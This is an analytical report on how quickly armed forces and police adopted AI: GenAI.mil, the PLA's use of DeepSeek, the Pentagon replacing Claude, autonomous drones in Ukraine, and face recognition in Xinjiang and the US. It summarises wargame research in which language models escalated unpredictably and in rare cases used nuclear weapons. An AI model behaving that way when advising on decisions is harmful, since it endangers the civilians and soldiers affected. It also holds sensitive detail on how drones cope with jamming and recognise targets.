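One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that it gave the official no API access (a connection through which other programs can use the model), no way to build agents and no help inside an email inbox. The official said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a personal subscription to Claude.

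The department's own statements seem to conflict with part of this complaint. Nextgov reported that by April users had built more than 100,000 agents on the platform with a Google tool that takes instructions in ordinary language. MeriTalk's *Training, Leadership Key to Expanding GenAI.mil Adoption Across DOD* reports that in July the Marine Corps' AI lead, Major Christopher Clark, listed API access among the platform's features and said a wider version was coming. Access may differ between offices. The official's complaint may also have been about agents that work in a person's own files and mail, where people spend much of their time.

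Other complaints concern reliability. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* describes early doubts about invented answers and about the platform's default use of stored Google search results. One defence official called the site "a collection of stovepiped commercial products". Navy guidance also bars personal and health information from the platform, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), so it cannot be used for much personnel and medical paperwork.

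User numbers show wide access, but they are a poor guide to integration. GenAI.mil reached 500,000 users in a week and a million in a month. CDAO (2026) reported 1.6 million on 23 June, and Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said 1.7 million a week later, so the 700,000 after the first million took about six months. The official figure at the end of August was still "more than 1.7 million".

On 23 September, Stanley said that up to two million people a week were using the platform, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. For that to be a normal week, everyone who had ever logged in would have to come back, along with some 300,000 new users in little more than three weeks. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted more users, but the number is probably a peak or a loose estimate. Stanley also said that only about 80,000 people in the department had used AI before GenAI.mil.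 That is hard to reconcile with the 700,000 users of NIPRGPT, unless he was counting only regular users of the old tools.

Not all of the growth was voluntary. Before Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, called it "organic" in April, a Navy memo had made GenAI.mil the required platform for this kind of work and told commands to move to it by the end of that month. One official told Vincent that they refused to see any team member who had not run their work through AI at least once. But Clark said in July that some Marines were very hesitant, and he thought the spread of use would depend on training.

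Kliger's team did give examples of real gains. A lab director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting of contract documents from weeks to hours. A user at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database in three months that would otherwise have taken several years. The department chose these cases of individuals who found a good use for the tool. They are evidence that parts of the work can speed up a great deal, but they don't show how common such gains are among more than a million users.

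### DeepSeek in the Chinese armed forces

Chinese military units could skip part of this process. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with open weights on 20 January 2025, so a unit could use it without a contract and keep its data on its own servers. The unit still had to secure those servers and decide who could use them.

By March 2025, according to the South China Morning Post, hospitals run by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, were using R1 to suggest treatment plans to doctors, with the data held on local servers. That puts first fielding two months after R1's release, compared with a lag of 18 months or more in the United States. Measured from ChatGPT's release, however, the Chinese hospitals' lag is almost 28 months, longer than the Pentagon's. The shorter figure shows how fast a military body can adopt a good model once it is free to download,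 while the longer one includes the wait for such a model to exist. Hospitals are also easy first users, because their doctors do much the same work as civilian doctors, and none of it involves classified operations or an enemy.

Reuters, in *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (October 2025), counted a dozen PLA tenders, or invitations for companies to bid on a contract, from 2025 that named DeepSeek and only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. The first of the dozen therefore appeared within nine months of R1's release. Reuters also described a military vehicle running on DeepSeek that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled in February, within weeks of that release.

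A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy on a given date and that it expected to have the money. In the terms used for Maven, it is evidence of a programme start. It doesn't show that any company won the contract, that the product arrived or worked, or that soldiers relied on it. An award notice would show only whether a company won. The PLA does not advertise its most sensitive purchases, so public tenders probably over-represent office software, training and research. A unit may also name DeepSeek because it is the best-known Chinese model, but accept another. The count of twelve to one is fair evidence of which company Chinese buyers had in mind in 2025, but weak evidence of how much the PLA used its models.

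Norinco's vehicle is even weaker evidence, because a manufacturer can put a new model into a display vehicle before any army has asked for one. Reports of the Pentagon's contracts deserve the same caution, but American users, contractors and officials also talk to reporters, which makes it possible to check some announcements against what happened next.

### Planning a campaign

Strategic planning means deciding a campaign's goals, the order of its operations and which forces to commit. It needs separate treatment from Maven's targeting work because errors are harder to catch. A reviewer can compare a proposed target with a picture, but a flawed plan may look sensible until the enemy responds, and even then nobody can know how another plan would have gone.

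The Pentagon began buying language models for military analysis and planning in March 2025, when the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, announced a contract with the data company Scale AI for Thunderforge. The programme was to combine language models with simulations so that staff could draft and test possible courses of action, starting at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The contract does not establish that either command has used the tool to plan a real operation.

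Hegseth's January memo went further. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", meaning from the overall plan to individual strikes. Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation. Their first demonstrations were due by July 2026, a deadline the department missed.

The best-documented use is more modest, writing orders for an exercise. Military Times reports that the department told Congress in May 2026 that the 18th Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order, the document that tells each unit what to do, for an exercise in the area of US Southern Command. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, while a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months. The work was therefore roughly four to six times faster, and the saving in labour was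 even greater. This comparison measures writing time, not the quality of the plan, and an exercise order is not tested against a real opponent.

Beyond that, the evidence is mostly general statements and reports from unnamed people. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) lists modelling and simulation, and operational planning, among the uses of Claude in US national security agencies. Amodei runs Anthropic and was defending its value to the Pentagon at the time, but the company was in a position to know how Claude was used. The statement gives no example of a plan that Claude helped to write.

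Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) cites Stanley, by name, on how long it would take to move away from the Anthropic products then in use in US operations in Iran. This officially confirms that Claude had a part in the war there, but the details of its role come from unnamed sources. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carries a BBC report in which people familiar with the system say that staff fed Maven's data into Claude and other models to identify potential targets and compile one-page briefs for senior officers. Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude to select targets in Iran. These accounts cover analysis and targeting, and none describes a model choosing the aims or sequence of the campaign.

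There is less public information about the Venezuela raid. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon used Claude, but public reports do not show whether the model helped to plan the raid or only summarised intelligence for the planners.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described Claude on classified networks as more like a chatbot than an independent agent. She said it sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. If so, Claude could affect a plan only through what people read. That influence can still be large, because a commander who has time to read only one page depends on whoever or whatever chose its contents.

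Wargame research gives some reason for caution. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models played the leaders of eight invented countries. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models played without human advisers and are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about what happens when an officer uses a current model to draft options. In China, Reuters reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they estimated would take human planners 48 hours. The university researchers' claim is about speed and does not show that any Chinese headquarters plans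 this way.

### Replacing Claude

The time allowed for removing Claude from the Pentagon indicates how deeply language models have entered US military analysis. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on Claude's use, Hegseth ordered the department to label the company a supply-chain risk, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. He gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

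A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that exchanging one model for another was simple. The hard part was dealing with everything people had built around it. Technicians had to disconnect each integration separately, and a replacement had to pass security review before it was used on a classified system. Users also had to relearn their work. People who spend months with a model learn which requests it handles badly and which answers need checking, and that knowledge doesn't transfer to a new model. Kahn worried that in the first weeks staff would watch for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

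On 17 March Stanley said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had made the change "months ago". On 5 October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. That was 220 days after the order and more than five weeks past the deadline.

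There are conflicting accounts of the final stage of the change. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the final week of September for intelligence work and operations against Iran, and several sources said it was embedded in Maven. Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy, and the BBC's sources included contractors who may have lost work because of it. Both accounts could be accurate if Palantir had moved the main Maven system while some teams kept older connections to Claude.

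The 220 days overstate the technical difficulty. The Pentagon was changing software during a war, when few commanders would choose to disturb a working system. Courts were also still hearing Anthropic's challenge, and a federal judge in California sided with the company on 27 August, six months after Hegseth's order. An appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, and ten days later the department announced that it had finished. Some offices may have waited for the outcome of the case before making the change.

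A shortage of supply explains little of the delay. Anthropic had offered to keep its models running for as long as a handover required, and it kept the service on. Within hours of Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. The department also had the authority to switch suppliers, but it still needed seven months to undo about 20 months of integration.

Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, and the department now runs several. He said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Having several suppliers should make it easier for the Pentagon to drop the next one. But Hegseth's order changed only which company's model analysts used, and they kept using language models throughout. If a rule banned the use itself, the Pentagon could not switch to another model, and the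 staff who now draft and search with these models would have to work without them again.

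## A capable model and a working weapon: autonomy in drones

A language model can run in a data centre and reach its users through a screen, but a drone has to carry its software into places where an enemy is jamming its radio and hiding from its camera. Turning a working program into a working weapon therefore takes longer. The start of the lag is also harder to date, because some weapons attacked targets without further human action decades before modern AI.

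### Weapons that chose targets before deep learning

In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles in the last seconds of their flight. Once sailors switch on its automatic mode, it searches the sky, picks out fast objects heading for the ship and fires at them. Israel's Harpy, which entered service in the 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. It detects radar transmissions, compares them with a stored list of radar types and dives on any radar that matches. Both are autonomous weapon systems by the usual definition, so armed forces had such weapons about thirty years before AlexNet.

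Both weapons had targets that were easy to recognise. A working radar can be identified by its transmissions, and hardly anything except a missile flies at a ship at several hundred metres a second. Even so, during the 1991 Gulf War the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett mistakenly fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and a few rounds hit the Missouri.

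A truck under a tree gives off no such signal, so a drone attacking it without a pilot has to identify it from an ordinary camera picture, using a computer cheap enough to lose with the drone. Steckler points out that American weapons had automatic target recognition, guidance in the final approach and backup navigation long before modern AI, and that the biggest change is the scale and cost at which forces can now use them. The capability date for these drones therefore depends partly on price.

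The arrival of a capable model can reasonably be dated to 2014 or 2020, depending on what the drone has to do. Skydio, an American drone maker, traces its software for following a moving object to 2014, when it was meant for filming athletes. Such software is enough for a drone that chases a target its pilot has picked. For a drone that finds its own target, 2020 is a better date. That year the company Ultralytics released YOLOv5, a free neural network that finds and labels objects in video and can run on a small computer. AlexNet came out in 2012, but it couldn't show where in a scene an object was.

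### From software to weapon

A drone that costs a few hundred dollars has little room for computing power, and every extra sensor adds weight and drains the battery. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that run on such hardware perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. They detect familiar kinds of vehicle reasonably well but have trouble telling a working tank from a wreck. Models that can reason about a whole scene are too slow for battle.

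Ukrainian firms work within these limits by training small models on small sets of pictures and retraining them often. CSIS's March 2025 study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes one product, ZIR, as a module about the size of a bar of soap. Its makers trained it on public images to recognise infantry, cars, trucks, artillery and tanks.

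The drone must also know where it is when jammers block satellite signals. One method estimates movement from the way the ground shifts between camera frames, and another compares the camera's view with stored satellite pictures. How well both methods work depends on height. Skydio's drones at first could not see enough detail to navigate above 30 metres, and the company needed better software and a lot of flight data to reach 300 metres. Satellite pictures are most useful to aircraft that fly high, and small drones near the ground have no comparable pictures to match against. Ukraine's long-range strike drones cross a 60 km belt of jammers along the border, then typically follow more than 1,000 waypoints to evade air defences. One of the most successful, the Lyutyi, still relies mainly on an operator for its final approach.

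Jamming also cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Russian units often protect a valuable vehicle with a portable jammer that works within 200 to 300 metres. Target recognition once worked from about 300 metres, so a drone had almost no room to find its target before it lost contact. By early 2025 its range in combat averaged 1 km and reached 2 km in the best conditions, so a drone could lock on from outside the jammer's reach. Many units got around jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone. The cable cannot be jammed, but it adds weight and limits range.

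Armies respond to better target recognition with better deception. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns, and in an American test Marines fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. A model that works when the factory installs it may not work a few months later, so developers have to keep collecting new pictures and retraining.

Factories then have to fit the module into drones that differ from one workshop to the next. CSIS reports that adapting the ZIR kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 with cheap Chinese parts and cheap labour. The United States restricts Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones there is "literally 100 times more expensive".

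Training is the only step that onboard AI makes much shorter. Soldiers told Steckler that FPV pilots, who fly by watching video from the drone's camera, need about three months to become minimally effective. Operators can learn to use an autonomous feature in 30 minutes to a day. Ukraine nevertheless trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people still outperform the available software on most missions.

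### The sequence in Ukraine

Remote piloting came before autonomy. FPV drones spread after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and their weakness was the link to the pilot. CSIS's interviewees described signal delays of two to three seconds. A vehicle moving at 80 km/h covers about 45 to 65 metres in that time, so it has already left the place where the pilot sees it on the screen.

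Software that guides the drone through the last stretch of flight removes that delay. The pilot finds a target and flips a switch, and the software draws a red square around the target and takes over the controls. In a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. The drone continues even if the link fails. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon system.

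Both countries had been working on drones with this kind of machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of that year's production. At the 2026 rate of about 9,000 drones a day, that many would last little more than a day. Ruzic's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026) dates the first use of Bumblebee drones to early 2025. These drones, funded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, can complete an attack on their own, and by that spring they had flown more than 1,000 combat missions.

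Automatic target recognition arrived at about the same time. The software marks possible targets on the screen, and when CSIS described its use in 2025, a person still decided whether to attack. By then the software had reached the front line, but mostly as basic object detection and tracking.

Group flight has advanced least. Ukrainian forces had carried out only small experiments by early 2025, and nobody had fielded a swarm in which drones make decisions together and adapt to losses. In January 2026 The Fourth Law's chief executive called the state of swarming "overstated". The groups in use still flew under at least one pilot's control.

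| Function | Who chooses the target | First fielding in Ukraine | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Pilot | 2022 | Most drones |
| Guidance in the last stretch | Pilot | About 2024 | Common |
| Automatic target recognition | Software suggests, pilot decides | About 2024 | Growing |
| Search of an area without a pilot | Software | 2025–2026 | Small share |
| Coordinated swarm | Software, as a group | No confirmed date | Experiments |

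Russia is the clearest case of routine use. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar, describes the Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft that volunteers first built in garages. Reports of its use in battle began in May 2024, and the state then paid for mass production. Its guidance software follows whatever moving, high-contrast object the operator has locked on to, without identifying what the object is. Every mass-produced version now includes basic AI functions. Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone, compared with about 400 of the more expensive Lancet.

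The Molniya reached large-scale use about 16 months after its first reported use, whereas Maven took about eight years from the start of its programme. The Molniya's software was easier to adopt because it does much less than Maven's and an operator can use it without changing how a headquarters works. Its large-scale use still came about eleven years after Skydio's tracking software of 2014.

### From 10–20% to 70–80%

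The most widely repeated figure on the subject comes from CSIS's Ukraine study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The study calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but those ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times.

If each drone has the same chance *p* of getting through, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones for each success. It would need five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones, which agrees with CSIS's estimate that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine. The module would pay for itself many times over, both at The Fourth Law's price of $50 to $100 and at the $300 Steckler later gave.

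CSIS researchers interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone makers rather than running a trial. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct, but some of those companies sell the technology. A controlled comparison would send both kinds of drone, with similarly skilled pilots, against similar targets on the same days. Without one, other explanations remain possible, such as units saving their best drones for targets they expect to hit. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt, since a rate counted from lock-on leaves out every drone lost on the way.

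The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. The same study reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without AI, so the success rate with AI would be 1.4 to 2.7 times theirs. Last-stretch guidance therefore seems to help most by making an average soldier nearly as useful as an expert. Success in these figures means arriving within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target, and a hit on a tank's thick front armour may not destroy it.

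Later writers have repeated the numbers without adding to the evidence. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites them as proof that the effect is "already measurable". The improvement is probably real, given how quickly both armies bought the technology, but its size is uncertain.

A high success rate is also possible without much autonomy. Ruzic cites a Russian claim that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets by mid-2024. He writes that the Lancet's makers use smuggled Nvidia computers for autonomous targeting, and one operator has described an AI feature that takes over at the end of an attack. But Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of Lancets hitting fast boats told CSIS that the drones moved as if a person were flying them.

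### What was autonomous by 2026

Most drones still had pilots, according to a June Reuters report in Cyprus Mail, *Ukraine’s defence AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (2026). Steckler wrote in August that every unmanned system in the war needed at least one pilot. Ukraine captured a Russian position in April using unmanned robots and drones and no infantry, but the machines were not necessarily autonomous. In a similar operation near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered the ground robots by remote control.

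Some drones did search for targets themselves. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, found no reliable count but judged them a small percentage of the millions in use. Ukraine's Hornet was one of them. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, quotes a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes as saying that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them to Russian military targets. If this is accurate, the Hornet works much like the Harpy, but it looks for vehicles and does not need its target to transmit.

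That is hard to reconcile with Steckler's statement about pilots, or with Ukraine's stated principle of keeping a person in the loop for combat decisions. An operator may approve the target over a radio link when there is one, or the launch may count as the human decision. Public descriptions don't rule out either. Marina Miron of King's College London told Al Jazeera that it was impossible to find out how far either side's claims of human control were true, in a report carried by Dominican Republic Post as *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026). One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expected operators to remain for some time, because an error on a 200 km flight could turn a drone against its own side or against civilians.

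The strongest physical evidence of full autonomy comes from the wreckage of a Russian drone, the V2U. McAuliffe says Russia began fielding it in early 2025. CSIS reports that it carries an Nvidia computer, apparently running YOLOv5, and that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communications, so nobody could have steered or stopped them after launch. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

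CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. It treats this as a group decision and suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings painted on their wings, but concedes that this explanation is an inference. The incident is weaker evidence of autonomy than the later wreckage, because V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the group.

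The lag from YOLOv5 was a little over five years if the modem's removal marks first fielding, and under five if the V2U's first appearance does. Measured from AlexNet, the lag is about thirteen years or slightly less in either case.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, one of them a student, Tetiana Bubynets. Kramer reported in the New York Times that an experimental AI system had guided it. According to The Insider, Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage believe that operators sent the drone to that station and that it then chose a target itself. They think it had probably been trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and blew up nearby. It had an Nvidia minicomputer in place of an antenna.

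People chose the place and the kind of object, and software chose the object. That meets the definition, as does a Harpy, whose crew chooses an area and a list of radars. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But CSIS had written three months earlier that Russia was still developing the V2U even though the drone had caused civilian casualties. So the July strike is better described as the first fatal case for which investigators have published a detailed account.

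### Libya, 2020

A possible earlier case comes from Libya's civil war. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked the retreating troops of General Khalifa Haftar in March 2020. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and many news reports presented the attack as the first time an autonomous drone had hunted people.

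The panel, however, described what the weapons were programmed to do. It did not establish that anyone had used the autonomous mode in a particular attack or that a Kargu-2 had killed someone. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select and attack people without an operator's command. A drone that can fly with or without a pilot leaves much the same wreckage either way, whereas a V2U without a modem could not have had a pilot.

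If the Libyan attacks were autonomous, autonomous drones were first fielded in 2020, the year YOLOv5 was released and about five years before the V2U. On the published evidence, 2020 is a possible date for first use and 2025 a probable one.

### The American record

American forces had more money than Ukraine's but moved more slowly. Replicator delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands. It had no budget of its own because Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks wanted to avoid new bureaucracy, so the armed services funded it and required its team to use their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming in Ukraine.

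Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a main cause of the shortfall. One office managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another managed its munition. Limited factory capacity also reduced deliveries, and units received the new weapons without guidance on how to use them. Better recognition software would not have solved these problems.

The programme's remaining work passed to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, while a separate competition, Drone Dominance, offered more than $1 billion in contracts for cheap drones. A Ukrainian company, SkyFall, won the first phase with the British firm Skycutter. Their drone scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The drone, which a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, beat the American entries in a contest that counted ease of use and speed of production.

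Another American weapon reached combat much faster. SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, and US forces were using it in the war with Iran less than a year later. SpektreWorks had copied the design from Iran's Shahed drones, which had already been proven in thousands of attacks. LUCAS is good evidence that the Pentagon can buy a simple weapon quickly, but little evidence of how quickly it can adopt autonomy.

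The US Army's attempt to team helicopters with drones lasted much longer. In Iraq in 2006, the 25th Combat Aviation Brigade paired Task Force ODIN's drones with Apache attack helicopters. A.T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The task force had constantly improved its equipment and methods, but the Army did not build on that approach. From 2014 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone that needed a long launch procedure and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could. Apache crews, already busy, had to manage the drone through poorly integrated cockpit equipment.

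Some units began leaving their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the pairing and continued it until 2025. In 2024, months after announcing its end, the Army was still publishing papers praising it. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons, blames a culture that treated drones as accessories to helicopters and rewarded officers for reporting success. His squadron was the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly because of its commitment to the pairing.

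Nineteen years after the first trial, the Army had still not moved to routine use. Humans operated the Shadow throughout, so the delay did not come from waiting for a better AI model.

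## Surveillance: how fast it followed, and when the laws came

Police surveillance needs much less new equipment than the US Army's helicopter-and-drone teams did. A city that wants to recognise faces usually already has street cameras, photographs of known offenders and a police force with a budget for finding people. It still needs software, which a supplier can install on existing servers or offer through a website.

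China's national camera network, Skynet, dates from 2005 (Barrett 2018, *In China, Facial Recognition Tech Is Watching You*), about nine years before software could match faces as well as people can. The software is also cheap. In March 2026 criminal investigators at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) bought a year's access to a face-search service for $63,000 (Biometric Update, *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal*), less than the price of one Switchblade loitering munition.

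Surveillance mistakes also do the buyer little harm. A military loses a drone when it misses, but a false match gives a detective a bad lead, and most of the harm falls on the person wrongly suspected. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. It was the first publicly known American case of its kind, and the department went on using the technology.

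### How accurate is accurate enough

The capability date for face recognition depends on whether the task is verification or identification. Verification means checking whether two photographs show the same person, while identification means searching a whole database for one person, as a detective with a picture of an unknown suspect needs to do.

Face recognition first worked for verifying identity from good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software, and Live Science's *Feds* reports that the best programs wrongly rejected a true match 20% of the time in 2002 and 1% of the time in the next round, in 2006. Border agencies could use such software because a traveller stands still and faces the camera. Changes in lighting, expression or age still spoiled the results.

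Two research papers removed much of that weakness in 2014. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) described a system built at Facebook. The system locates points on a face, uses a three-dimensional model to turn the face to the front, and passes the result through a neural network with more than 120 million adjustable values. The network, trained on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 Facebook users, reduces each face to a list of numbers, and two photographs of one person should give similar lists. On 6,000 pairs of web photographs, the system was 97.35% accurate, compared with 97.53% for people looking at the same cropped faces.

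Within months, *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (2014) raised the score on the same pairs to 99.15%. The paper came from Tang Xiao'ou's laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. That year Tang co-founded SenseTime, which became one of the main suppliers of face recognition to Chinese police.

The test was easier than police work because its photographs showed celebrities and were mostly taken by professionals. On pairs of YouTube videos, DeepFace scored only 91.4%. Searching a database is harder still, because each added photograph is another chance of a false match. Suppose a program wrongly accepts 0.85% of pairs that show different people, which is the second system's error rate if its mistakes split evenly between false matches and missed ones. A search of 100,000 arrest photographs would then return about 850 wrong people. The operator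 can require a closer resemblance, but the program will then miss more of the people it should find.

NIST's search tests measure progress on the police task more directly. The share of searches that missed a matching photograph in the database fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018, according to NIST (2018), which tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers on 26.6 million photographs. All the best performers in 2018 used the kind of network that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Products varied widely, so a police force that chose carelessly in 2018 could still have bought a poor one. In the 2014 round, NIST found that no algorithm worked well on webcam pictures, for which searches failed about three times as often. Database size mattered less, since ten times as many photographs multiplied the rate of missed matches by only about 1.2.

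This gives three defensible capability dates: 2006 for posed photographs, 2014 for ordinary ones and 2018 for reliable searches of very large databases. The lags below run from June 2014, because by then software had nearly matched human accuracy on pictures taken without the subject's cooperation, which surveillance depends on. Measured from 2018, each lag is about four years shorter, and several are negative because police were using the software before it was reliable. New York's police have run face searches of arrest photographs since 2011. An unreliable program can still be useful if it gives a detective a list of candidates to check.

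Taigman and colleagues, whose paper closed most of the gap between machines and human eyesight in face recognition, wrote that this gap had served as "a buffer" against having to deal with the technology's social effects.

### Police use in China

SenseTime sold to police almost from the start. Barrett reports that its system went into service in Guangzhou in 2017 and that more than 40 municipal police forces had bought its products by October 2018. The company credited the Guangzhou system with identifying more than 2,000 suspects and helping police arrest more than 800 of them. These figures come from the supplier and do not include people the system misidentified. A rival, Megvii, supplied the software for Skynet, which a Chinese newspaper said had helped catch some 2,000 suspects since 2016.

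The best-documented use is in Xinjiang, the north-western region home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) traces a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform through public procurement notices that began in August 2016, a little over two years after the DeepFace paper. By February 2018 the platform appeared to be complete and in regular use in Kashgar prefecture. Its supplier belongs to a state-owned military contractor.

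Face recognition was only one of the platform's sources. Police had put cameras, some with face recognition, in places they considered sensitive, such as schools and the homes of religious figures. Other devices collected the identifying addresses of phones and computers, and checkpoints sent in number plates and identity card numbers. Officials visited families, sometimes daily, and entered their answers to questions about prayer and foreign travel. The software then sent lists of names to police and local officials, who had to act on them the same day. One official team wrote that the system flagged villagers who had let their phone contracts lapse without a reason. Interviewees told Human Rights Watch that police detained some of the people on the lists and sent them to "political education centers" without charge or trial.

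So the lag of under four years applies to a system in which face recognition played a modest part and much of the rest was ordinary record-keeping by a very large staff. Human Rights Watch later analysed the phone app that officials used to send information to the platform, and cited credible estimates that up to one million people were in the camps.

By 2019 police in Chinese cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou were also using the cameras to pick out Uyghurs, an ethnic minority, by their appearance and record their movements, according to a New York Times report relayed by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). One city in central China ran 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghurs. At that volume the checks were routine, five years after the 2014 papers. The software's accuracy is unknown.

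### Police use in the United States

American police got the newer software through a small company, Clearview AI, which copied photographs of faces from Facebook, YouTube and millions of other websites and let customers search them. It had copied more than three billion by January 2020. The New York Times investigation that exposed the company, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Use of Clearview AI's facial recognition app by law enforcement*, reported that the Indiana State Police were its first paying customer. They began trying the software in February 2019, almost five years after DeepFace.

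A year later, many agencies had used Clearview. BuzzFeed News published a list of 1,803 publicly funded bodies whose employees had used or tested it before February 2020. Its full data covered more than 7,000 people at nearly 2,000 agencies, or about four at each. The list counts an agency where one officer tried the app once the same as one that used it daily, so it helps date first use but is weak evidence of routine use. Like the soldiers who adopt tools before their commanders have a policy, many of these officers used Clearview before their agencies had one.

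The time from trial to purchase could be very short. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* reports that the US Fish and Wildlife Service began a trial in May 2020 and bought a subscription the next month. The US Park Police began a pilot in April 2020 and dropped it in June.

Figures from New York are a better measure of routine use. The city's police department ran about 26,000 face analyses in 2025, or roughly 70 a day, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*. The department requires a second examiner and a supervisor to approve a possible match before detectives receive the name. A city watchdog found that about a third of the searches the Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor.

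Judging by the city contracts and Xinjiang, Chinese police reached routine use around 2018, about four years after the 2014 papers and six after AlexNet. Project Maven took more than twelve years from AlexNet to reach the same stage.

### What patents and purchases can date

Research on surveillance often relies on patents or contracts because police rarely publish records of use. Neither directly measures the time between an AI advance and its use in surveillance.

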